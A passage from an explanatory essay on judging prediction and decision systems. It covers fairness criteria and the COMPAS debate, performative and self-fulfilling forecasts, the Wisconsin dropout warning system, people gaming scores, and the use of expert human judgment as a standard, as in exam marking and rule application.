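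Group B is worse off, because the court now wrongly flags 240 of its members instead of 60 and still misses as many people with a new arrest as before. If the tool can only sort Group B into a higher-risk and a lower-risk set, the developer would have to produce these numbers partly at random, by removing the flag from about a tenth of the higher-risk people and flagging about a quarter of the lower-risk people. The scheme works only for thresholds between 30% and 37%. With a threshold of 50%, the court would flag nobody in Group B.

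Better information makes the criteria easier to reconcile. If the tool could hold the false positive rate to 15% in both groups with the same false negative rate, any threshold between about 26% and 54% would work. Reich and Vijaykumar therefore advise against discarding informative data. In a test on COMPAS scores, their method removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated, but it randomly changes some people's scores.

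They also simulated a lender, using survey data on whether people could pay their rent and bills. With the most accurate scores, 80% of creditworthy people with more education got loans, compared with 66% of those with less. Their method brought both figures to 73% and raised the lender's losses by about 3%. Leaving sensitive facts out of the data, as lenders commonly do, lowered the figures to 60% and 52% and raised the losses by 14%. The simulated lender could satisfy both criteria at a modest cost, but some creditworthy people with more education no longer got loans.

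### When the labels are biased

All these criteria treat recorded outcomes as the truth, so a tool can pass a fairness test against arrests and still treat people unfairly. In the two neighbourhoods described earlier, 40% of released prisoners reoffend, but police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first and only a quarter in the second. If each neighbourhood has 1,000 released prisoners, police arrest 200 in the first and 100 in the second. Suppose that, measured against arrests, a tool has a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20% in both neighbourhoods, and that it is equally likely to flag people who reoffended without being caught and people who didn't reoffend.

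An auditor would find the same error rates in both neighbourhoods. But in the first, the tool flags 140 of the reoffenders whom police arrested and 40 of those they missed, or 45% of all reoffenders. In the second, it flags 70 of those arrested and 60 of those missed, or 32.5%. So people who did the same thing face different chances of detention depending on where they live.

People in the two neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate, so the theorem does not rule out meeting all three conditions when they are measured against actual reoffending. The conflict arises only when they are measured against arrests, where the base rates are 20% and 10%. An auditor could not see this without knowing about the unsolved crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, and warns that unequal chances of being caught could make her comparisons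 misleading.

### One threshold for everybody

A court that accepts the records still needs a rule for turning scores into decisions. One proposal starts from the costs of the two errors. Suppose that releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime is four times as bad as jailing someone who would not have. For a defendant with risk r, the expected cost of jailing is 1 − r and the expected cost of releasing is 4r. Jailing costs less when r is above 20%. More generally,

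threshold = cost of a wrongful detention ÷ (cost of a wrongful detention + cost of a wrongful release)

Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. These estimates would put the risk threshold for flagging someone anywhere from 28% down to about 6%, so people who agree on every defendant's risk can still disagree about many decisions.

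*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that a court should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can and then apply the same threshold to everybody. Two people with the same risk then get the same treatment. If the court sets different thresholds to equalise error rates, it will jail some people in one group while releasing riskier people in the other.

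Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this trade-off for Broward County. They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime and assumed that the court would jail 30% of defendants. With a single risk threshold, the court would jail 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no violent arrest in the next two years, it would jail 32% of those who were Black and 14% of those who were white. Separate thresholds for each group could equalise these last two rates, but the researchers estimated that released defendants would then commit 7% more violent crime. About 14% of those jailed would have been released under the single threshold. These estimates count only immediate effects and inherit any flaws in the arrest records.

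Applying the same threshold to everyone is fair only if the scores are fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants. In their example, Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%, and the court jails anyone whose risk is above 30%. The official uses Black defendants' criminal records to sort them into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a risk of 20%. Every score is calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, yet the court jails only Black defendants. Banks once discriminated in a similar way by judging applicants on their neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history. A calibration check would not expose this kind of discrimination, so someone has to ask whether the developer left out information that would have helped one group.

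Sometimes that information is group membership itself. Women are less likely to reoffend than men with similar records, so a score that ignores gender can overstate their risk. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high COMPAS score had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but badly calibrated by gender in the same county and years. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women to avoid this problem.

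Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold is sometimes wrong. A lender might set different standards for different groups to even out wealth in the long run, and a university might do so because all its students benefit from a diverse class. They see these as reasons to state the wider goal and pursue it directly, since equal error rates may not advance it. In a later version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that formal fairness criteria typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", which roughly means that another policy would do better on all the goals at stake, including diversity.

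### The case for equal error rates

The main argument for equal error rates is that unequal rates are unfair to people in the group that is misjudged more often. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan observe that if people who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in another, those with the higher scores "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Similarly, if juries convicted innocent members of one group twice as often as innocent members of another, few people would accept the explanation that more members of the first group were guilty.

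The comparison is inexact because a jury judges a past act, whereas a bail court predicts a future one. A group's false positive rate also depends on who else is in the group. In the worked example, the tool wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people in Group A who were not arrested again. Suppose police arrest another 1,500 members of that group for trivial offences, and the tool correctly rates all of them as low risk. The false positive rate drops from 30% to 7.5%, the same as in Group B, although the original 150 are no better off.

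Equalising errors can also mean making things worse for the group that had fewer. Philosophers distinguish a comparative complaint, that someone was treated worse than another person, from a non-comparative one, that the treatment was bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both. A man in Group A who spends months in jail for a crime he was never going to commit has both complaints. If the court raises Group B's false positive rate to 30%, it addresses his comparative complaint but not his non-comparative one, because he is still in jail.

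These objections are reasons not to make equal error rates a fixed target. They are weaker reasons not to measure error rates at all, because a large gap shows which group a tool's mistakes harm more and may be the first sign that its data about one group are poor.

Employers and universities often also aim to select the same share of each group. This conflicts with calibration too, since calibrated scores must average 50% in Group A and 20% in Group B. American employment law takes a middle course. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company promoted only workers with a high school diploma, which excluded most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, whatever its motives, because the diploma had little to do with how well people did the job. The unequal result would have been lawful if the requirement had been necessary for the work. To apply this rule, a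 court must decide what counts as good performance, which raises all the problems of choosing a criterion.

### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of these criteria are not requirements of fairness. He asks readers to imagine predicting coin tosses. Suppose two rooms each hold 20 people, and each person has a coin stamped with its true chance of landing heads. In the first room, ten coins have a 90% chance and ten have a 10% chance. In the second, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. A predictor reads each stamp and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%.

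On average, ten coins land heads in each room. Of the ten people whose coins land tails, the predictor wrongly predicts heads for one in the first room and four in the second, so the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. The false negative rates are also 10% and 40%, and the predictive values are 90% and 60%. Yet the predictor used the best possible information about every person and applied the same rule to all of them, so it is hard to see whom it treated unfairly. The scores are calibrated in both rooms, and calibration within groups is the only main criterion that Hedden's argument does not rule out. The rooms also have equal base rates, so error rates can differ even when the impossibility theorems do not apply.

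In a reply summarised on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, four researchers accept the coin example but say it does not apply to most automated decisions. Each coin has its own chance of landing heads, whereas a defendant's score is based on what similar people did. They think this difference matters morally, and that some statistical criteria may be necessary for fairness when a prediction about one person is based on data about others.

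The reply is strong because Hedden's example stipulates that every stamp is correct, and courts have no such stamps for real people. Equally good models can give the same person very different risks. When error rates differ between groups of real defendants, the cause might be a difference in the spread of risks, as in the two rooms, or the developer might have collected worse information about one group. Hedden has shown that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, but he hasn't shown that COMPAS was fair. Calibration can't show that either, as the example of the official who ignored white defendants' records shows.

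### Changing the decision instead of the score

All of these positions assume that a high score leads to jail. Ben Green challenges this in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022). He argues that the conflict looks inescapable because researchers study a single decision in isolation. In his view, reformers should also ask what social conditions produced the different base rates, and whether an unfavorable decision needs to have such serious consequences.

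Chouldechova's analysis shows why the consequences matter. She considers a rule under which people with a high-risk label get a longer sentence than everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is

extra time for a high-risk label × difference in false positive rates

If a high-risk label added two years to a sentence, then at ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months more on average than white defendants who would not. If the label added one month, the difference would be about six days, even with the same scores and error rates.

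A high risk score can also lead to help. Chouldechova mentions a federal tool that officials use to plan support for people on supervision, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that courts could offer released defendants social services, or replace pretrial detention with supervision. If a high score brings help with housing or addiction, the people with most reason to complain are those who needed it and didn't get it. In Broward County, COMPAS mislabelled white defendants as low risk at a rate of 48%, compared with 28% for Black defendants, so the same errors would then support a complaint that the tool was unfair to white defendants rather than Black defendants.

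The stakes cannot always be lowered. Some defendants are dangerous enough that a court will want to detain them whatever services are available, so it will still need a threshold for detention. An employer with one vacancy cannot make rejection painless. But where the stakes can be lowered, doing so helps everyone in both groups whom the tool gets wrong, and it does not require agreement on a definition of fairness.

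### What a developer still has to choose

The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so a court can't avoid the conflict by going back to human judges. If judges' estimates of risk are calibrated but imperfect, and base rates differ between groups, those estimates must also be unbalanced. Judges seldom write down a probability, so the imbalance usually can't be checked.

The theorem also does not justify errors that a more accurate tool would avoid. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS scores ranked two defendants correctly by risk only about two times in three. The criteria would still conflict in a more accurate tool, but in the worked example, raising the PPV from 70% to 90% would cut the false positive rates for both groups, from 30% and 7.5% to about 8% and 2%. The gap between the rates would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to about 6.

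The instruction "treat groups equally" is incomplete until someone specifies which quantity should be equal. That choice reasonably depends on how people will use the output, so a developer needs to know the intended use. A judge who reads a score as a probability needs it to mean the same thing for everyone, which is a reason to require calibration. The false positive rate deserves the most scrutiny when the output is used to decide whom to jail, and the false negative rate does when it is used to decide who gets treatment.

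## Judgments that change what they predict

Predictive validity, calibration and error rates all compare a judgment with a later outcome. This works well when the judgment doesn't affect the outcome, as when someone bets on a stranger's exam results. But some judgments do affect the outcome. An employment office predicts who will stay out of work to decide whom to train, and the training affects who stays out of work. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The label that a developer later uses to check the prediction is then partly a result of the prediction.

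### Performative prediction

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues gave a formal account of such effects in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it changes the outcomes or the population it is about. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language, where an utterance is performative if saying it performs an action, as with "I promise".

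Developers usually train a model to minimise its expected loss, meaning the average penalty for its errors. A common penalty is squared error, (forecast − outcome)². Ordinary training minimises the loss on data that already exist. In a performative setting, the data change once someone uses the model. If D(θ) stands for the data that appear after the release of a model with settings θ, then

performative risk of θ = expected loss of model θ on D(θ)

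There are two things a developer might aim for:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model brought about. Retraining on those data gives the same model again.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, so that no other model would do better on the data that the other model would have brought about.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality, because one set of data is enough. To check optimality, a developer has to know what would have happened under every rival model.

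Suppose a bank's applicants all look alike on paper, so the bank gives them all the same forecast. It charges more interest when the forecast is higher, and the share who default is

default rate = 20% + ½ × forecast

If the bank forecasts 20%, then 30% default. It retrains and forecasts 30%, and 35% default. The next forecast of 35% leads to 37.5%, and so on towards 40%, where the forecast matches the outcome and is therefore stable. The average squared error at 40% is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the bank forecasts 0% instead, only 20% default, and the average squared error is 0.20. No other forecast has a lower error, so 0% is optimal even though one applicant in five defaults. The error is lower because low interest makes defaults rarer, and rarer events are easier to predict.

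Retraining settles down in this example because each round halves the distance to 40%. If each extra point of forecast had raised the default rate by more than a point, the forecasts would have moved further away each time. The 2020 paper proves a general version of this condition. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is how much the data change per unit of change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data change. For squared error in the bank example, γ and β are equal and ε is ½, so the condition holds. The theorem requires a population that responds smoothly and a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks usually lack. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a stable model is close to an optimal one under some assumptions, but in general neither property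 implies the other.

### Two forecasts that both come true

Decisions with a threshold break the smoothness condition, because a tiny change in the forecast can reverse the decision. Suppose a jobseeker has a 60% risk of long-term unemployment without training and a 30% risk with it. The employment office thinks training is wasted on high-risk jobseekers, so it refuses training to anyone whose forecast risk is 50% or more.

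Suppose a model predicts that a group of similar jobseekers each have a 60% chance of staying out of work. The employment office refuses to train them, and 60% stay out of work. If the model instead predicts 30%, the office trains them, and 30% stay out of work. Both forecasts are calibrated and stable. An auditor who saw the records from only one of these scenarios would find nothing wrong with the model, and the office cannot use calibration to choose between the two forecasts.

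Squared error averages 0.24 for the forecast of 60% and 0.21 for the forecast of 30%. The second is lower because its outcomes are more predictable, not because the jobseekers fare better. If the risks were 80% without training and 40% with it, the errors would be 0.16 and 0.24, and the more accurate forecast would be the one that leaves twice as many people out of work.

### Accurate forecasts always exist

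Most employment offices that use forecasts would do the opposite and train the people at high risk. Suppose the office trains everyone with a forecast of 50% or more. A forecast of 60% leads to training and an outcome of 30%, while a forecast of 30% leads to no training and an outcome of 60%. No forecast comes true, and if the model were retrained on each new outcome, its forecasts would alternate between 60% and 30% forever.

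The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a published forecast in a way that makes it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that self-consistent forecasts can exist, but did not show how to find them efficiently. In 2025, Perdomo showed that a forecaster can always find them, even when decisions depend on a threshold, as long as the forecasts may be partly random.

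In the example, the office could pick a third of the jobseekers at random, give them a forecast of 50%, and give everyone else 49.9%. The first group gets training and 30% of them stay unemployed, while 60% of the second group, who get no training, stay unemployed. Overall, 50% stay unemployed, almost exactly the average forecast. Checking the forecasts of 50% and 49.9% separately would show that both are wrong, but a test that treats such similar forecasts alike would not.

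Perdomo's general method works as follows:

1. Treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.
2. For each new person, consider the possible forecasts. For each one, add up the errors in past cases, giving more weight to similar people who received similar forecasts.
3. Choose the forecast at which this sum is zero, so that the next error cannot add to an existing bias, whichever way the outcome goes. If no forecast gives zero, choose 0% or 100%, whichever will push against the bias.
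4. After many rounds, keep the forecasting rules from all of them. For each future person, pick one of these rules at random.

The method succeeds against an opponent who can choose any outcome, so it also succeeds against an office with a threshold. The remaining bias shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The forecasts satisfy outcome indistinguishability for any agreed list of suitable tests. The proof assumes that a forecast can change a person's outcome but not the facts used to make the forecast, so it does not cover people who alter their files to get a better score. Gathering the data also takes time, since an office might have to wait a year to learn whether each person stayed unemployed.

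These forecasts can be calibrated and still do harm. If the office had enough training places, it could give everyone a 50% forecast of staying unemployed and train them all. Only 30% would stay unemployed, so the forecasts would be 20 points too high, but far fewer people would be out of work than under the calibrated scheme.

Perdomo shows that forecasts that pass calibration tests can still be inaccurate. In his example, a forecast of up to 50% makes the event happen one percentage point more often than forecast, and a higher forecast makes it happen one point less often. A random mixture of 50% and slightly more than 50% passes the tests, but its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0% would fail a strict calibration test by one point, because the event would happen 1% of the time, but its average squared error would be only 0.01.

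### Two cases of misleading accuracy

In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, the philosophers Zezulka and Genin (2025) ask what kind of prediction would help people who have to make such decisions. They base their argument on two cases.

In the first, based on a scheme in Austria, caseworkers use predicted risk to decide who gets places on training courses. "Hawks" want to reserve places for people at moderate risk because they think people at high risk will fail anyway. "Doves" want to give the places to people at the highest risk. In earlier work with Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get onto the most effective courses, although they stood to benefit the most. Their high predicted risk was therefore partly a result of having been refused help. If the hawks got their way, high-risk workers would continue to be refused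 places and the predictions would keep coming true.

The second case comes from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. A model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. The prediction was accurate because doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would send asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

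People would discover the error in the pneumonia case when patients with low scores began to die, but they might never discover the error in the unemployment case, because the records would seem to confirm that the high-risk workers were beyond help.

### Self-confirming forecasts and forecasts with a purpose

One response to these problems is to look for forecasts that remain accurate after people act on them. Zezulka and Genin object that this can require bad outcomes. Predicting a low risk of death for asthmatic patients would lead doctors to send them home, where many would die, while predicting a high risk would lead to intensive care, where most would survive. To make the forecast come true, the modeller might have to predict a middling risk, so that patients get middling care and have middling results. They would then be worse off than if doctors had ignored the model.

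Another response is to let values shape the forecast. Some philosophers of science argue that researchers should take the most care to avoid the most harmful errors. But in the unemployment case, which error is more harmful depends on who wins the policy debate. Overestimating a woman's risk is worse if hawks will set the rules, because she will lose her place on a course, while underestimating it is worse if doves will set them. This approach also doesn't help with a self-fulfilling forecast, because the forecast comes true and leaves no error to avoid.

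A modeller could go further and choose forecasts for their effects. In an example that Zezulka and Genin invent, caseworkers in Graz train unemployed people who are labelled as moderate risks. Modellers who want to help women find work therefore give more women in Graz that label. The caseworkers eventually notice that the risk figures have shifted, stop trusting them, and start reserving training places for people labelled low risk, who are more often men. The modellers have made matters worse for the women they wanted to help, and nobody can now use the figures to find out people's real risk.

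A more open version is to state the goal and have the system recommend whom to train, but this helps only people who share the goal. Suppose Harry's system lists the hundred jobseekers who would gain most from training, and Doris's lists the hundred neediest. A jobseeker called Wallace is only on Doris's list. Neither list shows how much training would help him. He might be 101st in Harry's ranking and gain almost as much as the person above him, in which case Harry could accept Doris's choice without losing much.

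Zezulka and Genin propose that the model should instead predict what would happen under each available decision. For the jobseeker in the earlier example, it would report a 60% risk without training and a 30% risk with it. They write the ordinary outcome as

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D)

where Y¹ is the outcome with training, Y⁰ is the outcome without it, and D is 1 if the person gets training and 0 otherwise. A standard forecast estimates Y, so it contains a guess about what the office will do. "High risk" could mean that the person will fail whatever happens, or that the person will fail unless somebody helps. With separate estimates of Y⁰ and Y¹, a caseworker can tell these apart.

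Harry and Doris could then disagree about priorities while using the same figures. Zezulka and Genin used the Swiss data to estimate both outcomes for each worker and compare the two policies. Training the people at highest risk narrowed the gap between men and women without raising overall unemployment, because training helped high-risk workers more, so both sides could have accepted the doves' policy. They could not have learned this from lists of recommendations. In other cases, the two sides will have to give something up.

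### The difficulty of estimating what did not happen

The proposal addresses the right question, but the question is hard to answer because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. The model has to estimate the missing outcome from other people. This is the selective labels problem again, except that every person is missing a label.

Suppose 200 jobseekers have identical files. Half are highly motivated, which the files do not record. Motivated people have a 40% risk without training and 20% with it, while the others have 80% and 40%. On average, then, the risk is 60% without training and 30% with it. The estimates depend on how caseworkers chose whom to train:

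| Whom caseworkers trained | Unemployed, of those trained | Unemployed, of those not trained | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 motivated people and 50 others | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| 80 motivated people and 20 others | 24% | 72% | 48 points |
| 20 motivated people and 80 others | 36% | 48% | 12 points |

The course is equally good in every row, but a model trained on these records would learn the right figures only in the first. The office can't tell from the records which row it is in. Learning the right figures requires an assumption that statisticians call unconfoundedness. It means that among people with the same recorded facts, the choice of whom to train had nothing to do with how they would have fared. Zezulka and Genin accept that someone has to defend this assumption case by case.

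The pneumonia case is even harder. If doctors admitted nearly every patient with asthma, there are hardly any records of what happens to such patients at home. A model could fill that gap only by extrapolating from patients without asthma, which might lead it to underestimate the danger. Zezulka and Genin concede that the results of anything untried are hard to predict with statistical methods. In such a case, the system should report that the records do not contain the answer.

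They also assume that reporting the two figures does not change them, and think any such effect is usually small if the people who decide are not the ones who provide the treatment. For example, doctors might become complacent about a patient whom the model expects to do well in hospital, and a patient who overhears the figures might lose heart. Scale is a larger worry for training. If a course helps its graduates partly by putting them ahead of other applicants, its benefit will shrink as the office trains more people, and estimates from a small scheme will be too high.

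Some philosophers conclude that it is better to keep using ordinary forecasts. Thomas Grote and Oliver Buchholz point to decisions where the forecast has no effect on the outcome, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Judgments about people usually do affect the outcome. An ordinary forecast leaves the reader to guess what would happen under a different decision, and the reader has less information than the modeller. A randomised trial, which gives training to some people by lottery, removes the confounding in the table. It gives a reliable average effect for the people in the trial, but estimates for narrower groups need much larger trials, and someone must still choose the reference class.

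### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

People rarely measure how a prediction system affected those it scored. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It uses nearly a decade of data to evaluate Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which from 2012 gave middle-school students a score for their chance of finishing high school on time. The system used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, family income and school size.

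The system worked by the usual standard of predictive accuracy. About 97% of students it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high risk. But its purpose was to raise graduation rates, and the accuracy of its scores doesn't settle whether it did. If schools had used the warnings to help most of the high-risk students graduate, the warnings would have looked wrong.

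The system used cut-offs to turn a continuous score into risk categories, which let Perdomo and colleagues estimate the effect of the labels. Students just above and just below a cut-off are almost alike, but their schools see different labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to the label. The researchers estimated that a higher-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. Even with data on more than 200,000 students, the study could not determine whether the warnings helped a good deal or not at all.

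One possible reason for a small effect is that schools did not know what to do with the scores. The state recommended that they attend to high-risk students first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no firm guidelines on how to act, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. A randomised trial of similar systems in 73 schools in the Midwest found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no other measurable benefit.

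Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that the state needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in Wisconsin. Among students in the same school environment, personal facts such as test scores were only weakly related to graduation. They argue that the state could have used only facts about schools and districts to choose whom to help, with at least as much effect on graduation. The argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. It is also about allocating help across a state, so it is less useful to a counsellor choosing ten students from 300 in one school. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

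### Testing for an effect by assigning predictions at random

A developer who suspects that predictions affect outcomes can test this directly. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions to people at random, before anyone trains a model, and comparing what happens. It would not be enough to compare people whom a real model labelled high and low risk, because they differed to begin with. If the outcome occurs for a share a of one group and b of the other, the number of people needed in each group is about

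N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

where 3.84 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. For jobseekers with a 60% risk after one forecast and 30% after the other, N is about 21. If the risks were 60% and 55%, it would be about 750. These are minimum figures, because with N people in each group the average result only just reaches significance and the test would miss the effect about half the time. An office that wanted an 80% chance of detecting it would need about twice as many people.

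Their one test on real data concerned a fashion website that had placed products at random on the left, centre or right of the page. The position slightly affected what visitors to the men's section clicked on, but the test detected this effect in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The test can also miss an effect when a "high risk" label helps some people and harms others, because the averages may be equal. A negative result therefore does not prove that predictions have no effect.

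Random predictions about people can be unethical. A hospital, for example, should not tell doctors at random that a pneumonia patient is low risk. In the employment office, though, random predictions would amount to a lottery for training places, which is a reasonable way to share them if there are too few for everyone. The results would also give the office the two averages that Zezulka and Genin want it to know.

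Without some such arrangement, an office that acts on its predictions gradually loses the ability to check them. If it trains everyone at high risk, it will soon have no recent records of high-risk people who went without training. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about how well a model trained on one group will work for a wider population. The more people in the group change in response to predictions, the weaker the guarantee they can give. In the worst case, the group reacts in a way that confirms the model while the wider population reacts in a way that contradicts it, so the model's results on the group look better as they become more misleading about the population.

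They illustrate this with German employment records. Among 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded fact change within 14 days. Treating these changes as responses to predictions, they calculate with 95% confidence that a retrained model's loss on new people would exceed its loss on the training data by at most 0.30. The changes account for 0.29 of that. A model that gave everyone a 50% risk would have a loss of 0.69, so the guarantee is loose even though only 3% of people's records changed. They also simulated giving job training to between 1% and 50% of jobseekers, and the guarantee weakened as the share grew.

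These are upper limits on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller. They also apply when nobody knows how people respond. Rodemann and colleagues advise keeping the original model, trained before anyone reacted to it, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people react. An office could also assign a few training places at random each year. Some people would lose a place, but the office would keep its knowledge current.

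### Gaming and improvement

People can respond to the scoring itself, as well as to what institutions do to them because of it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a patient who knows that a hospital offers follow-up care to people at high risk of readmission. The patient might exaggerate their symptoms or say they have nobody to help at home. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict how well a student will do. They connect such cases to Goodhart's law, the rule from economics that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

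People sometimes respond to a score in welcome ways. A borrower who hears that late payments lower her credit score may start to pay on time, and she may then be less likely to default. A change is an improvement if it alters the quality that the score is meant to measure, and gaming if it alters only the score. Buying books for a child, for example, is gaming unless the child reads them. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved in 2020 that designing a score to encourage improvement requires solving a problem of causal inference. Any fact that correlates with success can help predict it, but a score that people will try to raise has to be based on facts that cause success.

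How people respond to a judgment also depends on how much effort each response takes. Suppose an employer gives applicants points for holding a certificate. They can earn it by studying for 100 hours, which teaches the skill, or by memorising past papers for five hours. Most applicants will memorise, and the employer will soon learn little from the certificate. The employer could replace it with a sample of real work, which is harder to do well without the skill.

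Raising the cut-off is a poorer remedy. Suppose good applicants score 70, weak ones score 60, and the employer interviews everyone above 65. Coaching adds ten points without making anyone better at the job, so weak applicants who pay for it now score 70 and get interviews. If the employer raises the cut-off to 75, it excludes them again. But good applicants now also need coaching to get an interview, and those who cannot afford it are excluded because weak applicants bought it. The employer would not see this in its records, since everyone it interviews is good.

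Keeping the scoring rule secret prevents some gaming, but it also prevents people from improving, because they do not know what to work on. Facts that nobody can change, such as age at first arrest, cannot be gamed, but they also give people nothing to work towards.

Whether a change counts as improvement also depends on what the score is meant to predict. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, a released prisoner who moves from the more heavily policed one to the other halves his chance of arrest without changing his behaviour. A model that lowers his score is correct if the score is meant to predict arrest, because that risk has fallen, but if it is meant to predict offending, he has gamed the score, perhaps unintentionally.

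## Using human judgment as the standard

Later outcomes are a poor standard when nobody records them or when the prediction helped cause them. For some judgments, they are also irrelevant. A failed essay is no better if its author later becomes a celebrated historian. If a building bans large dogs, nothing that happens later will show whether a tenant's dog was large enough to break the rule, so someone who knows the rule and has seen the dog has to decide.

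### The case for qualified judgment

English law treats university marks as a matter of expert judgment. According to the University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment*, the body that reviews student complaints uses "academic judgment" to mean "a matter where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", which includes marks and grades. Perlen (2023), in *A Doctrinal Analysis of the Academic Judgment Immunity within Higher Education*, notes that academic judgments are the only university decisions with legal immunity, and that judges have applied this immunity for centuries without a single definition or test of what it covers.

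Applying a rule can also take judgment when nobody disputes the facts. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, so the rule plainly bans ordinary cars, even if people can argue about bicycles and roller skates. Fuller thought nobody can tell what the rule covers without considering its purpose. In *Jones v. Minister for Justice & Equality* (2019), Ireland's Court of Appeal had to decide whether an applicant for citizenship who had travelled abroad met a condition of continuous residence. The applicant's travel records could not settle this. The court considered the condition's purpose and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel.

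The argument works for verdicts about what someone has done, but not for predictions. If ten judges agree that a defendant will commit another offence and she doesn't, they were wrong. Qualified people can also be wrong about the facts behind a verdict, such as who wrote an essay. Human judgment is most plausible as a standard when the facts are clear and the only remaining question is how to judge them.

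### How exam boards decide which mark is right

English exam boards use human judgment as the standard for marking very large numbers of scripts. Senior examiners agree a "definitive" mark for certain answers, and the board mixes those answers into each marker's pile without identifying them. The board can then see how far each marker's marks differ from the definitive ones. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* points out that this procedure treats the principal examiner's mark as absolutely correct and every departure from it as an error.

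Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, accepted in its *Review of quality of marking in exams* (2013) that equally skilful examiners will sometimes give the same long answer different marks. It also accepted, in its later *Marking consistency metrics*, that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark. Tes, a magazine for teachers, gives the example of an answer with a definitive mark of 18 for which an examiner might be able to justify 17 or 19.

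Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reported that the chance of a paper receiving the definitive grade was about 62% in history and over 85% in physics. These figures are for single papers, and a pupil's final grade usually combines several. The gap may be due to more careless marking in history, to history answers more often deserving any of several marks, or to both. Ofqual's data don't separate careless marking from justifiable differences, so nobody can say how much of the gap is error.

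### Asking about facts and asking about violations

A developer who wants a model to apply a rule could ask people for facts and let a program decide whether the rule was broken. For a dress code, people would say whether a skirt is short, and the program would report a violation whenever they said yes. Balagopalan and colleagues found that this method produces harsher verdicts than asking people directly whether the rule was broken, even though it looks more objective.

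The researchers invented four codes, each with three banned features, and collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each code. A picture or comment broke the code if it had any of the banned features.

| Code | Banned features | Extra violations implied by the factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
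| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in apartments | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscenity | Under 8 points |

In one condition, 20 people who had not seen the code looked at each object and said whether it had each feature. In another, 20 different people read the code, said whether each object broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. The study recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks.

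The gap appeared for every code, but it was statistically significant for 37.8% of individual meals and only 3.5% of comments. It was generally more common among objects whose features people disputed, reaching 63% for disputed meals.

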